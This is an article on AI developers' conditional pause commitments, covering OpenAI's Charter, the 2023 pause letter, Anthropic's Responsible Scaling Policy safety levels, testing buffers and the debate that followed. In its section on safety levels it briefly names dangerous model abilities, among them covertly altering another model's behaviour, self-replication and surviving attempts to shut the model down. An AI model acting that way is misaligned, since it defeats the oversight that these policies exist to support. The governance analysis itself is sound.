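# Conditional pause commitments: how AI developers promised to spend a lead on safety

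## Spending a lead on safety, and early promises to slow down near danger (2018 to mid-2023)

A conditional pause commitment is a promise by an AI developer to halt some or all of its work if its models become dangerous faster than it can make them safe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a forerunner of these commitments in 2018. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed policy built around such a promise in September 2023, and several competitors followed.

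These promises come from frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They usually depend on a capability threshold, a specified model ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards include securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), limiting misuse, and checking how the model behaves. A pause can apply to training a new model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. The difference matters a good deal because a company that delays a release while it continues training loses revenue but may keep its technical position.

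### What it means to spend a lead

A developer's lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its best model. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and stops training for four months to work on safety, while its rival carries on. The developer has then spent four months of its lead on safety and has two months left. A developer with no lead can also stop, but its rival then moves ahead immediately.

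Writers on AI risk were discussing the idea by 2023. *Stopping dangerous AI*, a forum post from that year about how an ideal developer would behave, attributes the amount of slowing near the dangerous point to the lead of safety-conscious developers combined with coordination among the leading ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave the name "Plan C" to the case where a leading company has only its own lead, of two to nine months, to work with. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a plan for much the same case, puts the pause at the point where AI systems could take over AI research, including safety research. The developer waits that long because more capable models can do more of the safety work during the pause. It then uses most of its lead but keeps some, the remaining two months in the example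 above, so that it can proceed carefully afterwards.

The roadmap also covers a situation where the leader can slow down and keep nearly all of its lead. If a rival advances mainly by stealing or copying the leader's models and methods, the rival will slow down too.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how much safety research could reduce risk during a pause. The developer in the model divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI models and safety research. Gan fitted the model to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On those figures, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly risk of catastrophe in about 2.9 months, so a four-month pause would reduce the risk to roughly two fifths of its starting level. Keeping the risk from the most capable AI model in the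 scenario under about 1 percent a month would take nearly six halvings, or at least 17 months. That is far longer than a six-month lead, so much of the safety work would have to happen alongside development. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the result is best read as an illustration of how much depends on that productivity. In the model, a pause in training also prevents the danger of creating a stronger AI model only while the pause lasts, and does not remove the danger from AI models already in use.

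No one knows exactly how long the leads are. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Both estimates can be right, because the first is how far behind the rival is now and the second is how long it would take to cover that distance, presumably at a slower pace than the leader's. The second estimate is the time a leading developer could spend on safety.

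### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI made the earliest of the written promises in its 2018 Charter, and it concerned another developer's lead. OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

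A promise of this kind would help a careful developer that was ahead. If OpenAI were its closest rival and kept its word, the developer could slow down without OpenAI overtaking it, and its lead would then be its distance from the next closest company. OpenAI would give up its own attempt to build AGI first. The trigger for this is vaguer, since OpenAI said only that a "typical" condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It did not name anyone who would estimate those odds or judge whether a competitor was value-aligned, and a company in a race has an obvious motive to find that its competitor is not. In the same document, OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because, it argues, policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

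OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in mid-2026, including the clause. By then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), without the clause. Altman expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may well be right in practice, though Altman neither mentioned the clause nor withdrew it.

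In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman described several possible forms of restraint in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and thought that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would likely be important. OpenAI would also change its practice of continuous release if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

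None of this has a trigger that an outsider could check. Developers were to agree on the limit on computing power among themselves, so OpenAI would have had no obligation to adopt one alone. Altman partly answered the question of who decides. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and a nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, even cancelling its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. That answer depended on the structure lasting. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI later restructured into a for-profit company and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

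The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the post within days in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, but might also notice that the company had no plans to change anything yet. In a passage that RealClearBooks (2023) reprinted, Alexander described OpenAI's promise as applying only "at some indefinite point". His point about timing is hard to fault, though the analogy is a little unfair because Altman did describe OpenAI as already becoming more cautious about releases.

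Anthropic came closest to the later policies. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, said that safety might turn out to be easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. In the last case, Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". In a case just short of that, the response could be to put collective effort into safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic added that the signs of such a situation might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though it might be in one until it had good evidence otherwise. It did not say what evidence would count in either direction, or whether it would halt if others carried on.

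Anthropic went further in one sentence, which said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate both its models' capabilities and their safety. Anthropic had not yet specified the threshold, the standards or the evaluator, but the plan had the parts of an if-then commitment: a capability threshold, a required level of safety, and no further development without it.

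Anthropic could also point to its handling of the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It delayed the release and not the training, so the episode shows Anthropic forgoing publicity and revenue more than letting rivals catch up technically. Anthropic said it began to release Claude once competitors had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models, and it did not cite any new finding about Claude's safety.

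The researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Core Views*, found the document unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain how it would resist that pressure if it meant to. A later forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, went further. It alleged that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward, and that the company then did push it forward. Even if the post is right about what people heard, it would be difficult to hold Anthropic to an impression.

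### The 2023 open letter

Two weeks after Anthropic's post, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a quite different kind of pause in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They quoted Altman's "at some point" sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

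The letter called for the pause to begin immediately, regardless of what developers had discovered about any model, and to include "all key actors". If developers would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If every developer had stopped together, none would have spent any of its lead, since a company six months ahead in March would still have been six months ahead in September. This is the attraction of a universal pause, but it depends on everyone stopping, so the proposal needed a way to check compliance. The signatories asked for a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time, did not explain how verification would work. They also did not say what should happen if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready.

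More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No developer announced a pause in response. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no specific requests of the companies whose leaders signed it.

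Altman said in April that OpenAI was not close to GPT-5, and told a US Senate hearing in May that it had no plans to start training the model within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what the letter asked for part of 2023, while Google was building its Gemini model. Without a commitment or any verification, outsiders could not have told a pause from an ordinary gap between projects, and OpenAI remained free to change its plans.

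In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead", but credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable and feeding a burst of political activity. It is difficult to say how much of that activity the letter caused, because ChatGPT was already drawing so much attention. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping, and that the outcome was no surprise.

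Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's leaders, objected to conditional pauses in general on the letter's first anniversary. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), he accused even the safety-minded companies of experimenting until their systems became "manifestly dangerous" and only then considering a pause. This is a fair objection to any threshold that developers can recognise only after crossing it. Setting the threshold some way below the danger would help, but only if developers can tell roughly where the danger begins.

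### Why a promise to slow down later is weak

The companies' promises all left the hard decision for later. This creates a problem economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when someone makes it may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, and would be better off if everyone believed it would never pay for dams and levees. But people can see that once the houses are built, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the government protects them. In the mathematical version, a policymaker in the second period chooses the best policy while taking first-period decisions as given, and so ignores how expectations of that policy affected those decisions. Kydland and Prescott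 emphasised that this happens even when the policymaker cares about the entire future and predicts it correctly.

A developer that promises to pause near danger is in a similar position. When it makes the promise, the dangerous model is some way off, so it gives up little by promising. When the model arrives, it is probably the most valuable thing the company has built, and competitors are close behind. Rivals can foresee this, and if they expect the leader to continue, its promise gives them no reason to slow down. In a 2025 summary of a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, published by 80,000 Hours, the interviewer raised this worry, writing that competitive pressure could prove "irresistible" once AI systems were improving AI systems, and that no company had committed to a figure for how much AI labour it would move to safety work. A game-theory paper, *Cooperating against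 Catastrophe* (2026), finds that two evenly matched firms both pause when their models are only a little more capable than safety methods can handle, and race when the models are far beyond that point. If real companies behave similarly, a pause gets harder to obtain the longer they put it off.

A developer may also have a good reason to drop a planned pause, such as test results showing that the model is safer than expected. Acting on new information is not time inconsistency, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, especially when the developer runs the tests and judges the results.

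The usual remedy is to fix both the trigger and the response in advance. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) gives the example of failing banks. Supervisors with full discretion might announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, then let one stay open because closing it is expensive. Bankers who expect this leniency will run their capital down. A rule that forces supervisors to act at 5 percent gives bankers a reason to stay above it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to name a capability, specify a test for it, and state that it will halt if the safeguards are missing.

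Buol and Vaughan acknowledge that rules have drawbacks. Discretion is worth more when the environment is uncertain, and a decision-maker with a strong reputation may be believable without a rule. AI developers in early 2023 had some grounds for citing uncertainty, since nobody knew what the first seriously dangerous model would look like or which test would reveal it. But they had much less of a track record to make them believable without a rule.

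A rule also needs a means of enforcement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attached a penalty to the promises described here, and the nearest thing to a hard device was the power of OpenAI's nonprofit to overrule the business. In American banking, the thresholds have been law since 1991, so a supervisor cannot waive them when they become inconvenient, whereas an AI developer can change a trigger it set for itself. In July 2026, outside reviewers grading the companies for the Future of Life Institute accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

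## The first policy with a built-in pause (September 2023)

Six months after announcing its plan for "externally legible commitments", Anthropic published them in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) described abilities that would make a model dangerous, listed the safeguards such a model would need, and committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It credited the approach to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. A week later, ARC Evals published its own explanation of the approach. The group became an independent nonprofit called METR that December.

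### METR's concept

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the general idea. A developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling models until those protections improve. Scaling means making models more capable, with more computing power or better algorithms.

METR wanted a developer's policy to name the test results that would indicate further scaling was unsafe and the protections the developer was relying on. The policy would explain how the developer planned to catch early warning signs, and whether it was prepared to pause if a model produced those results before the protections were strong enough. The developer would also give outsiders some way to check that it was following the policy, and would not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

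METR's main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a bioweapon. Its developer would have to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and would need security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and develop no further models with the same ability until its security improved.

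Some abilities that AI models might develop would require protections far beyond anything available. METR suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly bring that danger closer.

METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where dangerous abilities appeared. The original version of ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* called this a "pragmatic middle ground". It also described adoption of an RSP as a strong and reliable signal that a developer would recognise danger and react properly. After feedback from readers, METR edited the post in October. It dropped the "middle ground" phrase, wrote that adoption should "ideally" be such a signal, and added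 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

One reader of the original post objected that a commitment conditional on risk depends on which risks the developer notices. The reader argued that a test can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe without a scientific breakthrough. This seems right, and Anthropic conceded much of it in its policy, writing that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. METR also had the opposite worry, that tests sensitive enough to catch every danger would constantly produce false alarms.

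### The safety levels and the abilities that mark them

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It defined catastrophes as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A higher level requires stricter safeguards.

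ASL-1 covers models with no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought its competitors' models were probably at that level too. An ASL-2 model may give out some information about biological weapons, but that information is either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be useful.

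A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two".

Only the second of these thresholds had a number. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, among them writing a simple computer worm and secretly altering another language model's behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought a model with a 10 percent success rate could probably be improved easily. A model would reach the threshold by passing half of the tasks, which meant at least three of the five. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still working out the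 threshold and the tests with outside experts.

The autonomy threshold is a number, which makes it easier to check than a description. But *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found the threshold difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

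Anthropic measured its models' danger against a world without other advanced AI, a choice that would matter a great deal later. It might move a model down a level if defences against bioweapons improved, but not merely because a competitor had released something equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". This is a standard of absolute risk, which counts all the risk a developer's models pose, even if rivals' models already pose the same risk. The alternative is marginal risk, which counts only what a developer's models add to the existing risk.

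### When to test, and how hard to try

Anthropic committed to testing for next-level abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, a new technique that achieves the same performance with half the computing power counts as doubling the compute. A schedule based on raw computing power would not account for such improvements.

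Anthropic also committed to testing every three months, because a model can improve after its main training ends. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on specific material, and give it tools such as a web browser. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company used the three-month tests to recheck its most capable existing model.

Testers also have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still have the knowledge, and a thief could get at it by training the refusals away. Anthropic therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability immediately, or could gain it through further work costing less than 1 percent of the model's total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. Anthropic expected that safety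 training could "almost certainly" be removed within this limit, so refusals would hardly ever keep a model below the threshold.

The last number is a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold gap between tests because a model might cross the warning level just after passing one test and keep improving until the next. The buffer also allowed training to continue during the tests.

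### How much time the buffer gives

If effective compute grew at a steady rate of tenfold a year, it would take 12 × log₁₀ *k* months to rise by a factor of *k*. A fourfold rise would take about 7.2 months, and a sixfold rise about 9.3.

In the worst case, a model passes a test when it is just short of the warning level. The next test comes 7.2 months later, when effective compute has risen fourfold. The model reaches the real threshold when effective compute has risen sixfold, 9.3 months after the warning level. That leaves Anthropic about two months to finish the tests, interpret them and stop training. If a test falls exactly when the model reaches the warning level, Anthropic has the full 9.3 months.

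The answer is moderately sensitive to the growth rate. That November, Anthropic's chief executive said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year. Applied to effective compute, that rate would leave 2.3 months. A later estimate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is much higher, at about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after training. At that rate, the worst case leaves 1.4 months.

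These yearly rates describe progress across successive models, and a single training run can move faster. A four-month run at constant speed that ends at six times the warning level would go from four to six times that level in its last 40 days. This is why Anthropic's provision for testing partway through a run matters.

Two months is a short time to build safeguards, but the buffer only had to let Anthropic stop in time. The pause would then last as long as the safeguards took. The calculation assumes that somebody can measure where the real threshold lies, and in practice Anthropic could not. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques. It had also run one round of tests three days late, and had run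 others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The delay was trivial, but the missing buffer was more serious because the whole schedule depended on it. Anthropic dropped both the sixfold figure and the 1 percent figure when it revised the policy in October 2024.

### Which safeguards hold up training, and which hold up release

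Anthropic divided the required safeguards into two kinds, as METR had in its bioweapons example. Containment measures deal with the danger of merely possessing a model, and Anthropic had to have them in place before training one at that level. Deployment measures deal with the danger of people using the model, and had to be in place before anyone inside or outside the company used it.

For ASL-3, containment mostly meant security. Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals, terrorists or other attackers without government backing could steal the weights, and even a government should not be able to steal them without significant expense. Anthropic also had to restrict knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it.

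The deployment measures for ASL-3 required world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and to fail. This was a much more demanding commitment than merely running the test. Anthropic also had to run automated systems to detect misuse, and to keep records of its own staff's use of the model for at least 30 days.

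This division determines which kind of pause a developer must make. If Anthropic had the security for an ASL-3 model but could not yet prevent misuse, it could keep training but would have to delay release. If it lacked the security, it would have to stop training, which would set a company in a race back further. Under version 1.0, a training pause therefore depended mainly on how well Anthropic could protect the model's weights.

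### The pause

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the policy that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. In the policy itself, Anthropic explicitly committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in those circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

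The procedure began when a test result reached its warning threshold. If the containment measures for the next level were already in place, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate whether the model was close to the next level.

If the investigation found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would consider deleting them.

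Anthropic also planned for finding that a model already on sale was more capable than its tests had indicated. It would then stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. It did not expect to withdraw the model in most cases, because the buffer should have left some margin for error.

Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. Customers would keep access to models that had already passed the tests, so those models would continue to bring in income. The commitment addresses one cause of the time inconsistency problem, since a company that would run out of money during a pause is unlikely to begin one. Anthropic did not say how much money it would set aside or how long a pause it was planning for.

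Anthropic argued that the threat of a pause would also be useful in itself, because the company would have to finish the safeguards to resume scaling and so would have a commercial incentive to finish them early. Amodei told the summit that missing a deadline under the policy would directly affect Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products, and that the security and safety teams had greatly increased their hiring as a result. In May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8 percent of its employees worked in security-related areas and that the policy's targets had helped them set priorities. Some of that growth would presumably have happened anyway as the company's models became more valuable.

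The pause never took effect under version 1.0. When Anthropic replaced that version in October 2024, it still classed all its models at ASL-2.

### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it thought detailed definitions of distant levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It committed instead to defining each level before training models at the level below. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, be able to survive in the real world while people tried to shut it down, or greatly speed up AI research.

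Putting off the definition of ASL-4 was reasonable given how little anyone knew about such models, and the deadline had some force because Anthropic could not start training at ASL-3 until it had written the definition. But the company would then be writing the rules for the most dangerous models when it was close to being able to train them and had a commercial interest in doing so. It would lose most of the protection of making a promise early, before the promise becomes hard to keep.

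Under version 1.0, Anthropic also judged the results of its own tests, and no outsider had to confirm them before training could continue. In March 2023 it had planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. ARC Evals had since helped to test a model similar to Claude 2 and to design the autonomy tasks. The policy required outside reviews only of Anthropic's information security, though its sketch of ASL-4 suggested external audits of a wider set of measures, including the tests.

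The policy's weakest point is probably that it lets a company conclude that a test was too cautious. Such conclusions will sometimes be correct, and without this option a company would have to stop for false alarms. But the people deciding would know that training was halted until they reached a conclusion. METR (2024) warned that developers in this position might face intense pressure to construct new tests that gave the desired result, and would have ample opportunity to do so.

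The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members held no financial stake in Anthropic. The company had to publish any change before it took effect, and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter on how well the company was complying. These arrangements made it difficult to change the policy quietly, but the board could still change it openly without the trust's agreement. The board would also have to approve the new tests before a paused training run could resume, which was some check on the staff who wanted to resume it.

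### A pause with no set length and no reference to a lead

Version 1.0 sets no minimum or maximum length for a pause. Training would resume when the missing safeguards were in place. Anthropic had already started the security work for ASL-3, but it guessed that adequate security for ASL-4 would require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A developer that had not started early could face a pause several times longer than the two-to-nine-month lead that Greenblatt later assumed for a leading company.

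Anthropic did not mention the size of its lead either. It told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirmed that the earlier commitments had applied regardless of what other developers did. The 2023 policy thus promised a unilateral pause, meaning one that a developer makes whatever its rivals do.

If the missing security took five months to build, version 1.0 would require a developer to pause for five months whether it was six months ahead of its rival or level with it, even though only the developer that was ahead would have a lead to use up.

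A pause by a developer without a lead also does less for safety. It keeps the developer's own dangerous model out of the world, but a rival may soon have an equally dangerous one, possibly with weaker safeguards. Under the absolute standard, this does not justify continuing, because Anthropic had ruled out treating a competitor's dangerous model as permission to build its own. Still, a company in this position would be the most tempted to continue and to decide that a test had been too cautious. Its best way to avoid the choice is to finish the safeguards before it needs them, as Anthropic intended.

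A paused developer would be in a better position if its rivals adopted the same policy. A rival could catch up as far as the threshold, but would have to stop there too unless its own safeguards were ready. The first developer to finish its safeguards would move ahead. Anthropic hoped for something like this when it wrote of a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems. Version 1.0 did not make the pause conditional on rivals adopting the policy.

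METR had suggested that a developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also keep testing and work with governments to limit all developers' scaling, including its own. Anthropic adopted a narrower exception that covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling threatened imminent global catastrophe, but not ordinary commercial competition, the most likely reason for a company to regret a pause.

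## The debate over pausing alone or only with rivals (autumn 2023)

In the weeks after Anthropic published its policy, AI safety researchers argued about it on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most participants thought AI could cause a catastrophe, and several would have preferred a worldwide halt. They disagreed about whether a company's promise to pause would help bring about such a halt or replace it, and about what a company should do if its rivals promised nothing.

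### The case for conditional pauses

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, made the most enthusiastic case for RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. People who wanted a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet. Hubinger thought that simply calling for a "pause" was too vague to act on.

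Hubinger's plan began with voluntary policies, which governments would then turn into law. At first, developers would only have to show that a model lacked some dangerous ability, which he thought they could test reliably by fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it could. Once models had the ability, developers would need to show that a model would not use it, and nobody knew how to test that. Hubinger wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap at this point. A developer that reached it before researchers understood the inner workings of models would have to stop scaling, and would have a strong reason to move resources into that research.

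Hubinger also expected companies to accept a future pause more readily than an immediate one, because they would be giving up potential value rather than value they already had. He is probably right, but this also causes the time inconsistency problem.

A reader who reviewed the post in early 2025 made a similar criticism. The reader wrote that companies were unlikely to pause alone for long enough to reach a reasonable level of safety, so only RSPs backed by regulation could be "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that regulation was the second step of his plan. The reader accepted this but thought the title implied more. The reader also no longer considered either good RSPs at most companies or durable regulation likely in the time available.

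Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design of RSPs, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He estimated that very good RSPs could reduce the risk from AI perhaps tenfold if companies implemented them well, but added that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. For the time being, he considered it defensible for a developer to continue its work if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk.

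Christiano thought the probability was well over 90 percent that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold was early enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He was less satisfied with the process for changing the policy and wanted effective independent oversight in addition to the board's approval.

Holden Karnofsky had spent months helping to get companies to adopt RSPs, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 percent if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on more capable general AI, the hardware for training it and the relevant algorithms. The pause might last decades, perhaps with small advances in between.

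Karnofsky worried about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, the people most concerned about risk might leave AI development to those least concerned. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training models beyond the current frontier, even without international enforcement, but would have opposed a weakly enforced executive order that the next administration was likely to cancel. He had little confidence in either judgment.

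Like METR, Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about the danger could all support conditional pauses. Agreeing on some conditions for a pause also leaves room to add others later.

One reader replied that a compromise is no improvement if people wrongly believe it is enough. Companies have more incentive to pass a test than to make a model safe, so a flawed test could make dangerous models look harmless. Karnofsky had considered the risk that governments would settle for RSPs. He expected governments to treat company policies as a minimum where support for regulation was strong. Where there was little support, he thought an industry norm of conditional pauses would be a considerable gain. He did not really address his critics' fear that RSPs would themselves reduce support for regulation.

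### Campos and the "white knight clause"

Simeon Campos, who had been working on technical standards for AI, wrote the most detailed attack in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that in other dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level. Anthropic had described abilities and safeguards without estimating how much risk would remain. When it called an event "unlikely", it could have meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 model was to cause human extinction, and they guessed several percent a year. Anthropic had published no estimate to compare with theirs.

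Campos also objected to the exception METR had suggested for a developer that considers its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous. He called it the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead to protect the world from worse companies. He wrote that every company thinks it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would argue that they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would argue that they were preventing a concentration of power. Having to inform the government would not deter them much, since the clause applies only when the government has already failed to act.

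METR had proposed the exception because RSPs might slow down cautious developers while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. To use it, a developer had to admit that its scaling was no longer safe, which could seriously hurt a company that needs to keep safety-minded researchers. Even so, Campos was right that the company would decide whether its own excuse was valid.

His alternative also depended on what rivals did. A company would promise to follow a set of safety measures, but only if all other companies above a certain size did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government approved the arrangement under competition law. This promise is easier to verify than the white knight clause, because outsiders can check whether other companies have signed an agreement but have to take a company's word for how dangerous it believes its rivals are.

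A defender of RSPs replied under the post that few people on either side thought the existing policies were sufficient, and that the real disagreement was whether adopting them in law would make better regulation easier to pass later. Campos thought there might not be time for a second attempt, while the defender expected many more opportunities as AI grew in economic importance.

### Whether an easily met standard is a pause

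Several critics on LessWrong doubted that Anthropic had promised a pause. To train models beyond the ASL-3 threshold, the company had to complete a list of security measures and publish its definition of ASL-4. The critics pointed out that it could do both whenever it liked. The security work was expensive, but it did not depend on how a model behaved or on research that might fail. To the critics, a pause meant that Anthropic would want to continue and be unable to, and they could not picture that happening.

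Defenders answered that this was meant to give Anthropic an incentive to finish safeguards early, and that it would still have to halt training if the dangerous model arrived before the safeguards were ready. One defender conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to stop scaling. At one point, a prediction market prompted by the exchange put the chance of Anthropic pausing for at least a month at 35 percent.

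Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the safeguards need more work than can be finished between the warning and the model reaching the threshold, training pauses for the remaining time. Under version 1.0, the warning could come as little as about two months before the threshold. If six months of security work remained at that point, Anthropic would have to pause for four months, even though it knew how to do all of the work. The critics were right, however, that Anthropic could avoid the pause by starting early, and it had already started.

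A requirement that nobody knows how to meet is much stronger, because a developer can start early and still fail. Christiano expected ASL-4 to include such a requirement, since he thought a convincing case for the safety of those models would need new science. But Anthropic had committed only to defining ASL-4 in time, and the critics thought it could meet that commitment with a definition that required very little.

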